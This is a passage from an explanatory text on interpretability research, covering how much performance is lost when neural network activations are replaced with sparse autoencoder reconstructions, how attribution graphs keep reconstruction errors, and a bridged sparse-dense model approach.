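Suppose the normal loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 8 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.25. The share recovered is 95 per cent, which is high only because removing a whole layer does so much damage. A model with a loss of 3.25 might be much less capable than the original.

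The drop in quality is clearer when expressed as the amount of training compute that would give the same loss. In 2024, OpenAI reported that passing GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder made it perform like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Replacing the activations with a more readable version therefore made performance much worse, even though GPT-4's own weights were unchanged. Better autoencoders may have reduced the drop since then.

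The loss in performance can be much smaller in an easier test. In Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers, replacing the original features with an autoencoder's latents lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point when the labels were correct. This test was easier because only the final features changed, and the new classifier could learn to use them. The later layers of a language model do not adapt to changed features unless someone retrains them.

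Researchers can avoid the loss in the network's performance by keeping the part of its activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. As Shi and colleagues describe, attribution graphs include these reconstruction errors as separate parts of the explanation. This preserves the network's output but leaves the explanation incomplete, because some of what produces the output has no readable description.

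Gao and colleagues are trying to combine replacement with a new architecture. They train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Training the sparse model still takes a lot of compute, so they suggest limiting it to a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception, instead of explaining everything the dense model does.
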